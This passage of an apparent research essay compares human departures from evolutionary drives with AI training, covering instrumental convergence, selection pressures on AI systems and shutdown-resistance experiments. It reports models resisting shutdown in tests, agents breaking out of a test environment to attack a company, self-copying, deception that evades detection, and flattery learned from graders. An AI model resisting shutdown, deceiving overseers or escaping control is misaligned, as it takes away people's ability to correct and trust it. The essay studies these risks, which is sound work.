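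Evolved drives may also be why people follow the rule. A boy who takes the vow because he is terrified of hell is overcoming lust through fear. A man who reviews his vow at forty, understands what he has given up and renews it comes much closer to the first reading, though his congregation's esteem may help him keep it.

Fasting shows Frankfurt's structure most clearly, because hunger does not go away when a person decides to ignore it. She wants to eat and also wants to keep the fast, and she wants to act on the second desire. Some religious ascetics go further and try to rid themselves of the appetite. Stanovich counts eating less fat and sugar among the cases in which reasoning overrides the automatic systems. A sceptic could answer that the dieter wants to look attractive, which is itself an evolved motive. Both may be right, since reasoning connects eating less now with looking better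 later, while the evolved motive provides the motivation. Illness can also make people refuse food, so refusing food is not enough to show that a person has reflected on her desires.

Dying for a cause, which looks like the most complete defiance of survival, includes several kinds of death. A mother who dies saving three children may leave more copies of her genes than if she had stood back, so selection could have favoured the impulse. A fighter who is certain that a martyr's death leads to heaven may value his own future as much as anyone does. His belief changes his P, the outcome he expects from dying, but his U may be ordinary. Dawkins similarly says that such a belief can immunise people against fear. The hardest case for the second reading is someone who expects no afterlife, has no relatives to protect, has thought about it for months, and dies for strangers. Loyalty to a group and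 the hope of being remembered may still influence such a person, but they do so through a judgement about what is worth dying for.

Suicide is a different matter, because it usually reflects suffering and not free reflection.

A defender of the second reading can always find some drive at work. If every other explanation fails, he can say that the martyr enjoys the thought of his own nobility. But then no possible action would count against the theory, and Häggström's account of goal change has the same problem. Hume would also have expected a desire behind every override, so finding one is little evidence for the second reading. A more useful test is whether the outcome would have been different if the person had not made a judgement about her own desires. By that test, some celibates, fasters and martyrs do overrule their drives, while most people who use contraception don't need to.

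### Whether anyone is left to rebel

Blackmore accepts most of Stanovich's description of the human situation but objects to the conclusions he draws from it. Stanovich argues that people should side with the "vehicle", the human being, against both genes and unexamined memes. But he also holds that no "I" in the brain is aware of and controls everything. Blackmore, who ended her own book on memes with the words "there is no one to rebel," asks who is doing the rebelling, and for whose sake, if the inner self is a myth.

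The first half of this objection is easier to answer. A brain without a central self can still judge its own drives and change its behaviour accordingly, just as a committee without a chair can still vote to change its rules. Dawkins never claimed more than this, since by the "we" who rebel he meant "our brains". Frankfurt's theory needs some desires to be about other desires, but it does not need a central self.

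Blackmore points out that a rational person who no longer believed in an inner self might put the whole ecosystem first, or the survival of human genes, or great science and literature, and in each case might sacrifice individual humans. Biology gives no reason to put the individual ahead of these. Stanovich agrees that people have no neutral standpoint from which to judge their goals. He compares judging them to bootstrapping, in which people use some of their goals and beliefs to criticise others, then use the improved set to criticise the rest.

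People do seem to change their minds by reflecting on their values, but where that reflection ends must depend on where it begins. Two people, one raised to value kindness and the other revenge, could both reflect honestly, remove every inconsistency they found, and end further apart than they started. The standards a person uses to reject a drive come from her genes, her upbringing or her earlier reflection on both. A machine that criticised its own goals would likewise have to begin with standards from its training.

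### Three conclusions about machines

People have drawn conflicting conclusions about artificial agents from the same human record. The hopeful one is that a machine may overcome bad programming. If Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals, a machine built to count sand might decide that the task isn't worth using up a planet. But the same ability would be risky in a machine whose goals were already tolerable. For example, a program that writes clothing advertisements might learn that children made the clothes. It might refuse to write more advertisements, which would do little harm, or it might conclude that it has a duty to sabotage the factories.

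Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the opposite conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect machines to abandon good programming, much as people abandoned spreading their genes. According to Hanson's summary in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), their premise is that the process that shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in new circumstances. Someone who knew only that evolution rewards reproduction, for example, would hardly have guessed that people would come to enjoy ice cream and sucralose, or use contraceptives.

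*A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book, answers the objection that many people do want children. It argues that if people cared about spreading their genes, men would compete to donate to sperm banks, but the banks have to pay them. Most tyrants also did not use their power to father thousands of children. The supplement then describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery, making her immune to every illness without changing her personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would be delighted to use it once it had proved safe, even though it would end their genetic line.

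This prediction concerns a treatment that does not exist, but it is plausible because adoptive parents love children who do not carry their genes. By analogy, the argument goes, an AI that cared about friendliness as loosely as people care about genetic fitness would eventually invent something that satisfied its version of friendliness but was worthless to humans, just as contraception lets people satisfy lust without spreading their genes. A trained AI might care more or less loosely than this, because training differs from evolution in several relevant ways.

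In the first two conclusions, the machine departs from what shaped it, as humans did when they chose against their biological programming. The hopeful version assumes that the goal the machine abandons is a bad one. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the abandoned goal is human welfare, and the people who built the machine lose what they wanted from it.

The third conclusion is that no serious departure occurred. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an essay on an online forum, points out that humans are more than ten thousand times as numerous as a typical great ape species. The essay adds that if intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of clever dinosaurs or elephants that died out around the time they invented technology, but they have found none. On this view, evolution gave people several overlapping motives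 to reproduce, so it does not matter that each motive fails in many individuals. If all of them began to fail, genes for consciously wanting many children would spread.

The lack of ruins is weak evidence, because there would also be none if no other species had ever reached that stage. In that case, humans are the only known example, and the survival of one species is not enough to estimate how often such species survive.

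### What counts as success

The disagreement is partly about the facts of population, which are mixed. The world's population doubled from about four billion to about eight billion in roughly half a century, and demographers expect it to keep growing for some decades, though more slowly. A commenter on the 2023 essay puts world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, a little above the 2.1 usually quoted for a stable population. Many developed countries are well below 2.1.

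Mostly, though, the two sides measure different things:

| Measure of success | Comparison | Result for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Humans with other great apes | Enormous success |
| Relative frequency | One gene with its rivals in the same population | Some genes gain and others lose |
| Use of opportunities | Children people have with children they could have | Large shortfall |

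Critics of the essay object that natural selection favours genes that increase their share, not the largest total number of copies. Stanovich also defines success by share. One critic describes a gene that helps its carriers a little but harms everyone in the species, including the carriers. In an invented example, the members of a species reproduce by copying themselves, and a share *p* of them carries the gene. Those without it leave 1.1 − 0.3*p* offspring on average, and carriers leave 10 per cent more.

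If a tenth of the population carries the gene at the start, the next generation is about 8 per cent larger. The gene's share rises in every generation because carriers always do better than non-carriers. When about half the population has the gene, numbers begin to fall. When everyone has it, each generation is 12 per cent smaller than the last. The species eventually goes extinct, leaving no copies of the gene, even though the gene's share of the population never fell.

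The reply in the discussion is that such a gene eventually disappears along with its carriers, so selection between groups and species favours defences against it. The critics answer that selection between genes within a population is far more powerful. They also object to defining a process's target as whatever it produced, because then no process could fail. *Evolution Solved Alignment* avoids this second objection by counting extinction as failure, but that is a very low standard. If women everywhere had an average of 1.5 children, each generation would be about 71 per cent as large as the one before, and a population of eight billion would fall below 300 million after ten generations. Humans would still outnumber a typical great ape species, the essay's own point of comparison, several hundred times over.

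The third measure is closest to what a designer would want to know. A couple who could raise six healthy children but choose to have two have used a third of their opportunity, even if the population around them is growing. Someone who built a machine to cure diseases would likewise be disappointed if it cured only a third of the diseases it could and spent the rest of its effort on something else.

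Some participants expect the shortfall in births to correct itself, because groups that have many children will replace groups that have few. Others reply that customs now change much faster than genes, and that large families tend to become smaller as countries grow richer, including in communities that resist the change. Both sides accept that people today often knowingly have fewer children than they could.

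Another remark in the discussion is that cattle are the only mammals more successful than humans by total body mass, and that they owe this to people who breed them for food. This undermines the use of numbers to measure success more than the remark's author seems to intend. If machines one day kept humans in similar numbers for their own purposes, that would be another success by the essay's measure. Very few people would agree, because large numbers are not what they want from the future.

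The human case shows that an agent's goals can depart from the process that produced them, and that reflection sometimes causes the departure. It doesn't show that the departure will be for the better. The capacity to put an idea above one's own survival has led people to shelter strangers from persecution, and also to blow up a bar in Belfast, one of Dawkins's examples of what blind faith can justify. Stanovich gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty about it. Huck's moral education has taught him that helping Jim is wrong, and he would have turned Jim in if he had been better at overruling his feelings.

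## Where the comparison between humans and artificial agents fails

Huckleberry Finn was taught to turn Jim in, but he sympathized with Jim because he had the feelings of a social species and had spent a long time on a raft with him. A machine that overruled its training in the same way would need a motive that its developers had not deliberately given it. Machines also differ from people in how they arose, how they learn and what they have to lose. Some of these differences weaken the fear that machines will seek survival and power as people do, while others weaken the hope that a machine could reject a bad goal.

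### Intelligence without a struggle to survive

In their 2019 Scientific American essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that a machine would have no reason to want to take over the world. They compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws. Intelligence helped our ancestors survive and gain status, so people associate it with the drive to dominate, but it does not produce that drive any more than horns do. Orangutans are very intelligent and live mostly alone. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so in them "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

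The animals are better evidence about dominance than about survival. An orangutan may not seek dominance, but it will still run from a fire. Natural selection gave every animal a survival instinct, so no animal can show what intelligence is like without one. The claim that a machine could lack the instinct therefore depends on the machine not having evolved, which rules out natural selection as a source but leaves others open. This is still enough to undermine the simplest comparison with humans, that machines will want power because clever people have wanted it.

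*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) lists other human traits that AI systems currently lack, including inherent mortality, a drive to reproduce and the need to exist as a separate individual. Without the last of these, it is hard to say what survival would mean for a model. A company can stop one running copy while thousands of others continue, or stop them all and restart them from the same file a year later. A model that wanted to survive might care about the copy, the file or the whole series of later versions, and human experience is no guide to which.

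### Drives copied from human writing

Language models did not evolve, but Bengio and colleagues suspect that they pick up evolved human drives by imitating the text people wrote. Estep compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on traits acquired during their lives, because the expressions people use most often become part of the model's structure. The same text also contains a great deal of human decency, and Estep cites growing evidence that leading models already share many human values.

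This copying could explain reports of models lying or resisting replacement. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry attributes such behaviour largely to the models' ability to continue a story. He cites Séb Krier of Google, who says that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would do, just as it will declare undying love in a romance. Estep likewise finds no compelling evidence that reported self-preservation is more than imitation.

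If they are right, the behaviour should depend heavily on the story. A model that resists replacement in a thriller should accept it in a story about a contented old machine, whereas a model with a lasting goal of survival should resist in both. Developers could then reduce the behaviour by changing the training text or the situations they place the model in.

But imitation can do damage once a model has tools. If a model with access to an email account plays a blackmailer and sends the letter, the recipient is threatened even if the model is only imitating. Imitation can also produce lasting dispositions. Children pick up ambitions by copying adults, and the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code developed a broadly unpleasant character from a few thousand examples. A machine could therefore acquire human drives from the text it is trained on, even though it never had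 to survive.

### Whether competition breeds selfish machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies might subject machines to natural selection. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others.

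AI systems vary because developers use different algorithms, data and hardware. *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) groups the ways they pass on characteristics into copying a model, modifying it and imitating its behaviour. The systems also spread at different rates, because those that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace people and other systems. Natural selection often favours selfishness, so Hendrycks expects competition to produce agents that deceive, seek power and have few moral constraints.

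*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and co-authors, calls a trait "selfish" if it expands the influence of AIs at people's expense, even in a system that does not know what a human is. By this definition, an AI is selfish if it automates a job and leaves the people who did it unemployed, or if it helps engineers build more intelligent successors that they understand less well. These effects may be serious, but a system could cause them without ever resisting shutdown.

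Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but object that these are only a minimum and do not determine which traits will evolve. They borrow the idea of a "Darwinian space" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who classifies evolving populations along dimensions such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes with small alterations, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Some populations are clear examples of Darwinian evolution, while others are marginal, such as empires, which compete and grow without having offspring, and most computer viruses, which multiply without mutating.

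AI development is a marginal case of Darwinian evolution in several respects. Most animals inherit their traits from one or two parents, but AI companies borrow ideas from many rivals at once. Engineers can replace a whole design instead of waiting for small improvements to accumulate. They also have some idea of what a change will do, while mutations are random. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is who does the selecting. Dog breeding satisfies all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet it has made many breeds meek and obedient, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing.

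They therefore regard present AI systems as domesticated, meaning that people control how the systems reproduce. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Domesticated systems need not be safe, since an army could select the most lethal ones, just as some breeders select vicious dogs. But Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks moves between two meanings of "natural selection". His premises use a broad definition that includes dog breeding, while his conclusion about selfishness depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses what survives.

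Whether breeders can keep a trait out depends on how often they detect it. Suppose, for illustration, that some versions of a model resist correction, and that this gives them a 10 per cent advantage with customers because they work longer without supervision. In each generation, developers detect and discard a share *c* of these versions. The ratio of resistant to ordinary versions then changes in each generation by a factor of

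1.1 × (1 − *c*)

The trait spreads if developers catch fewer than about 9 per cent of the resistant versions and declines if they catch more. If 1 per cent of all versions have the trait at the start, catching 20 per cent of them in each generation reduces that share to below 0.1 per cent after 20 generations. If developers catch only 5 per cent, the share rises to about 45 per cent after 100 generations. Breeding can therefore work with quite poor tests, but a test can favour versions that are good at passing it.

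In April 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher published a paper on "evolvable AI" that gives other reasons to doubt the comparison with animals. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, people will probably select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode their control over it. Boudry answers that decades of selecting chess computers for strength have not made them harder to control. That is true, but a chess computer can only choose moves, while an agent that writes and runs code can interfere with supervision in many ways.

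Müller, Steels and Szathmáry returned to the problem in July. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and could miss rare but catastrophic failures. (This is the biologist Viktor Müller, not the philosopher who wrote with Cannon.) Boudry points out that dog breeders also judged only outward traits for thousands of years, without knowing about genes. But a dog cannot work out what its breeder is looking for, as an artificial agent might.

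Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI that understood its situation might pretend to be docile, but they note that this assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. For selection to be the cause, hidden selfishness would have to grow over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this. In the illustration, *c* would have to stay below 9 per cent throughout.

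Boudry and Friederich draw their evidence that markets can reward safety from aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has more uses and its workings are more obscure. AI failures are also less visible than plane crashes, which are widely reported, because customers may never learn that a model misled them.

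### Systems that go feral

Animals go feral when they escape and begin to choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that, similarly, if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, blind selection could favour those that were hardest to switch off. Müller and colleagues reply that this scenario is no longer remote, citing experiments in which models copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that this behaviour is not yet the result of evolution.

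Copying alone would not start evolution, because perfect copies of a file do not vary. The copies would also have to change, perhaps by retraining themselves, and pass on the changes. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore propose assessing whether the whole system around a model contains a working evolutionary loop. This is more useful than asking whether the model is intelligent or deceptive, because even a fairly simple program could evolve if it were part of such a loop.

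Boudry thinks self-copying AI agents will probably escape. He supports a ban on releasing them, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the escaped ones. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Müller and colleagues are more worried because, as with antibiotics, any method that kills most of the escaped systems leaves behind those that can resist it.

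### Evolution, breeding and gradient descent

Selective breeding resembles AI training more closely than natural selection does, because breeders and developers both choose what to reward and what surroundings to test the result in. This difference bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that machines will abandon good programming, which they base on what natural selection did to people.

Training is also much more precise than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a suitable animal to be born and then accept all its other traits. In gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on an example, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. Gradient descent directly changes the network that will act, while evolution and breeding select genes, which build a brain that then learns.

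What the network learns may still differ from what its developers meant to reward. Suppose a small program gives an answer the score

*s* = *w*₁ × true + *w*₂ × pleasing

where "true" and "pleasing" are each 1 or 0. In training, every true answer happens to please the user and every false answer displeases them. The developers want a score of 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones. The squared error on a true answer is (1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂)², so training raises both weights by the same amount until they add up to 1. After release, the program meets flattering falsehoods and unwelcome truths for the first time.

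| Training | *w*₁ (true) | *w*₂ (pleasing) | Score for a flattering falsehood | Score for an unwelcome truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights start at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *w*₂ starts at 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Developers add flattering falsehoods with a target of 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three programs fit their training examples perfectly. The second selects flattering answers over true ones because it started with a bias toward flattery, which a language model might pick up in pretraining. The third selects true answers because the developers included examples in which the true answer was not the flattering one.

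Developers can train a model on examples that separate a proxy from its purpose. Human evolution had no such examples for sweetness and energy, because nobody could add sucralose to our ancestors' diet. The human taste for sweeteners is therefore weak evidence that a trained machine will confuse a proxy with its purpose, provided its developers anticipate the confusion. They will not anticipate every case. For example, if the people who grade a model's answers are fooled by flattering falsehoods, gradient descent will train the model to flatter.

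Another difference is that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them desire it. A language model can describe its developers' intentions in detail, so it at least has the concept that training would need to make it pursue them. But a model could understand those intentions thoroughly and still not act on them, just as an amoralist can understand ethics without acting on it.

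Animal breeding offers mixed evidence for developers who want a machine that never resists them. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, notes that cattle and pigs still struggle against slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. He suggests that AI developers should perhaps aim for the submission of a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten, so that a system never objects to being switched off. Developers have an advantage over farmers, because a new network's random weights contain no survival instinct. By the end of pretraining, though, the network has absorbed a great deal from human writers, whose drives are its closest equivalent to the instincts livestock inherit from wild ancestors.

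### What a machine could use to resist its training

A person who defies one drive relies on other drives. Someone keeping a fast still feels hungry, but her religious convictions, friends who fast with her and the memory of having managed it before may help her continue. To overcome a bad goal in a comparable way, a machine would need another source of motivation to oppose it.

A model with fixed weights has a few possible sources of resistance. Training may have given it conflicting dispositions, its input may contain a reason to hesitate, and many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a lender trains a model to make its loans sound attractive, and a customer asks whether a loan is cheap. The model drafts a reassuring answer, writes in its reasoning that the fees are high and the customer will be misled, and gives an honest answer instead.

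The lender did not train the model to do this, so the objection probably came from pretraining, where the model read many condemnations of swindlers. Dispositions copied from humans could lead a machine to resist being switched off, but they are also the most likely source of anything like Huck's sympathy. They can fail, because a developer who knows about them can try to train them away.

A model's resistance also doesn't last as long as a person's. The man who reviews his vow of celibacy at forty has changed over the years, and his decision will affect what he does afterwards. The conversation about the loan leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the next customer may get the reassuring answer. Estep compares the goals in such a model to water in a river, since users constantly bring new ones and take them away. Fixed weights make a model less likely to gradually reform itself or go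 bad in use, but they offer no protection if it was already bad when training ended.

Memory would change this even if the weights stayed fixed. If the model could save a note not to call the loan cheap, it would read the note before answering the next customer, and might later extend the rule to other products. It could also preserve a mistake or a harmful plan, though people can at least read and delete such notes. Continued learning would turn the model's conclusions into new dispositions, stored in weights that people cannot easily interpret. The model would then have something closer to a human lifetime, with more opportunity for moral growth and corruption.

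### What a deployed model has to gain

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that present systems lack a stake in what happens to them, which is more basic than memory. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is fooling birds, but the deception still serves an interest, because genes for better markings leave more copies. A deployed language model has no such stake, since "nothing about its future propagation depends on how successfully it 'deceives' anyone". Boudry concludes that such a model only appears to deceive.

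Boudry thinks the word "goal" hides a difference between evolved creatures and digital systems. An evolved creature's goals are drives that persist in every situation and are tied to a sense of self and a deep urge to survive. A digital system has narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. A language model sits idle indefinitely if nobody asks it anything. Boudry quotes Drexler, who points out that one AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up briefly for particular tasks, with no lasting entity to hold a goal.

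Boudry's critics reply that the language of motives is useful whatever its origin. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, says engineers at leading companies talk about their models' motivations because this helps them predict what the models will do. Müller and colleagues add that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. One reader of his essay expects that there will soon be agents with coherent goals over long periods.

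In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, which another reader calls functional self-preservation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents can pursue an assigned task to harmful lengths than that they act to preserve themselves.

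Human behavior also counts against Boudry's argument, because people who use contraception or die for strangers act on goals that need not spread their genes. A stake in replication can explain how goals arose, but an agent does not need one to have goals now. If training produced lasting goals without such a stake, the machine could pursue them without gaining anything in Boudry's sense.

Boudry also limits his claim to models "once deployed", but training contains a feedback loop. If an answer deceives the people who grade it and gets a high score, training strengthens whatever produced it. Companies can extend the loop by training new models on users' reactions to old ones. In Boudry's favour, they also try to remove deception when they find it, so training reinforces only the deception they miss. His argument is strongest against the idea that a model in use is secretly struggling to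 reproduce.

Estep argues that companies already do for AI systems most of what theorists feared the systems would do for themselves. Companies guard the weights against theft and tampering, improve the models, and acquire more money, energy and computing power for them. Estep expects control to pass gradually from people to machines in this way, possibly completely. A model's lack of a survival instinct would not prevent that outcome, because the people who profit from the model have their own reasons to keep it running.

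| Difference | Humans | Present systems | Permanent or a design choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural selection gave them survival drives | Engineers build them, but training text may pass on human drives | The lack of an evolutionary past is permanent; the training text is a choice |
| Selection | Largely blind, through surviving offspring | Developers, customers and regulators decide which versions continue | A choice, as long as people control copying |
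| Method | Genes build a brain, which then learns | Training directly adjusts the network that will act, using chosen examples | A choice |
| Sources of resistance | Other drives, a body, a culture and a lifetime of learning | Conflicting dispositions, the text supplied and written reasoning | Mostly a choice |
| Lasting change | Experience keeps altering the brain | Weights normally stay fixed, though saved notes can carry over | A choice that memory and continued learning would change |
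| Individuality | One body and one death | Many copies, which people can stop and restart | Copying comes with digital storage; giving a system one lasting identity is a choice |
| Stake | Genes have a reproductive stake, though people often ignore it | Nothing to gain from persisting once deployed, though training rewards some behaviour | A choice that would change if systems copied themselves and competed |

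## Whether artificial agents come to protect themselves

A system that gains nothing from persisting may still have a reason to stay switched on, because it can't finish its task if it stops running. Suppose the delivery planner expects a score of 9 from today's round and 0 from a day idle in the depot, and the dispatcher tries to switch it off. If the planner can block the switch, and nothing in its U counts against doing so, it will block it, because staying on has the higher expected score. This argument doesn't require the planner to fear anything, so it holds even if, as LeCun and Zador point out, machines never evolved a survival instinct.

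Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument in 2008, and Bostrom gave it a general form in his 2012 paper on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom lists staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. The claim applies only to systems that choose actions for their results, so it does not cover the Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose.

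### How often an agent with random goals avoids shutdown

The simplest version is a counting argument. An agent can bring about any one of *n* end states, and shutdown is one of them. Nobody knows what the agent values, so we draw a value for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent heads for the highest. No end state has an advantage, so each has a 1/*n* chance of being the best:

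chance that the agent avoids shutdown = 1 − 1/*n*

The agent avoids shutdown 90 per cent of the time when there are ten end states and 99.9 per cent of the time when there are a thousand.

The agent has the same 90 per cent chance of avoiding any other single end state, such as parking in Lisbon, because nothing in this calculation refers to survival. Shutdown differs from the other end states because it rules them all out and because people may want to impose it.

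*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result. Its model lets an agent make many choices in a row and does not require all values to come from one distribution. Suppose two actions lead to two sets of possible futures, and swapping some states would make the smaller set match part of the larger one. Then, for most reward functions, the action that leads to the larger set is better.

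A small case shows what "most" means. An agent can shut down, or stay on and then choose between end states A and B. There are six ways to distribute the rewards 5, 2 and 1 among shutdown, A and B. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of them, and staying on is better in the other four. Any three different numbers give the same count. This count gives every reward function equal weight, but a developer may be far more likely to produce some than others. As *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) notes, the theorem does not guarantee that any particular optimal agent will keep its options open.

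In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to any agent whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes, even if it does not choose perfectly. Applying the result to a trained system requires assuming that the system optimises the reward function used in its training. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power only to the extent that they do this, and nothing guarantees that a language model does.

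### From random goals to trained ones

A machine trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to have any of the other goals a mind could have. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers this a fair objection to Bostrom but sets it aside to see what would follow if goals were random. He finds that an ideally rational agent would lean toward leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later, but would have no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

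The counting argument is consistent with this, because staying on in that example also keeps nine end states open. If the agent could stay on only in a locked cupboard, with a single possible future, *n* would be 2 and the agent would choose shutdown half the time. Philosophers also disagree about whether instrumental rationality requires an agent to want to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that it does not.

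Gallow also objects to Bostrom's inference from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take to earn. A machine that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents have several goals at once. He could use the proceeds of a bank robbery, but he also values fairness and other people's welfare, so he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Anyone who concludes that machines would disempower humanity has to show that they would have few such scruples.

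In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry discusses HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills astronauts to prevent its disconnection and later pleads for its life. He compares AI development to dog breeding and expects selection for obedience to keep such an instinct out of real AI systems. This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to fear death, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose argument doesn't involve fear. HAL itself has an instrumental reason to avoid disconnection, since it tells the astronaut Dave Bowman that the mission is too important to let Bowman jeopardise it.

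Selection for obedience still matters, because it makes the agent's values less random. Suppose developers train the agent in the counting example to give shutdown on request a fixed value *v*, while the other end states still have random values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent accepts shutdown only if every alternative is worth less than *v*, which has probability *v*ⁿ⁻¹.

| Value of shutdown on request | Accepts shutdown, 10 end states | Accepts shutdown, 1,000 end states |
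|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2% | almost never |
| 0.90 | 39% | almost never |
| 0.99 | 91% | 0.004% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

When an agent has ten possible end states, training it to value shutdown at 0.99 changes it from usually avoiding shutdown to usually accepting it. The same training fails almost completely when the agent has a thousand end states, because one of them is nearly always worth more than 0.99. Real options resemble one another more than random draws do, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but they illustrate why a preference for obedience that works in a weak system might fail in a more capable one.

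Developers could also give the agent a preference about resistance itself. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six conditions, an agent will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it expects to do better when nobody presses it. One condition is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it interfered with the button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares an agent that does care about interfering to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when he asks. The delivery planner would behave like the dog if its U subtracted 1,000 for blocking the switch, as it does for a collision. Blocking would then score 9 − 1,000 = −991, so the planner would leave the switch alone and accept a score of 0.

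### Tests of shutdown resistance

Nobody can type −1,000 into a trained network, so researchers have to observe what models do when someone tries to shut them down. A model that resists may have a drive to survive. It may also be trying to finish its task, or imitating a story about a rebellious machine. Researchers can try to distinguish these explanations by changing the circumstances:

| Change to the test | Prediction from a drive to survive | Prediction from finishing the task | Prediction from imitating a story |
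|---|---|---|---|
| The user says shutdown matters more than the task | Some resistance continues | Resistance stops | Depends on the role the model adopts |
| The user says a newer model will replace this one | Resistance grows | No change | Resistance may grow with the drama |
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | Resistance continues if it suits the story |
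| Another model faces shutdown | No resistance | No resistance, unless the task needs that model | Resistance if loyalty suits the story |

Imitation is the hardest explanation to test, because a model can imitate an obedient character as easily as a rebellious one. A model's obedience might also hide a weak drive to survive.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the most comprehensive of these tests. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that it included more than 100,000 trials on 13 leading models. The models solved a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88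 to 95 per cent of the time.

Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Clearer instructions reduced resistance. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the user said this instruction took priority over all others.

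However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 per cent. Palisade varied the instruction's position in the prompt as well as its wording, which probably explains the conflicting figures. If so, the figures are evidence against a robust survival drive, which should not depend so much on position.

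Google DeepMind researchers suspected that it was unclear which instruction the models should follow. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt an earlier version of Palisade's test and ran it 1,000 times in each condition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a strict measure, counting any response other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
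|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| User says in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| User says that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| Same, but the user adds that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

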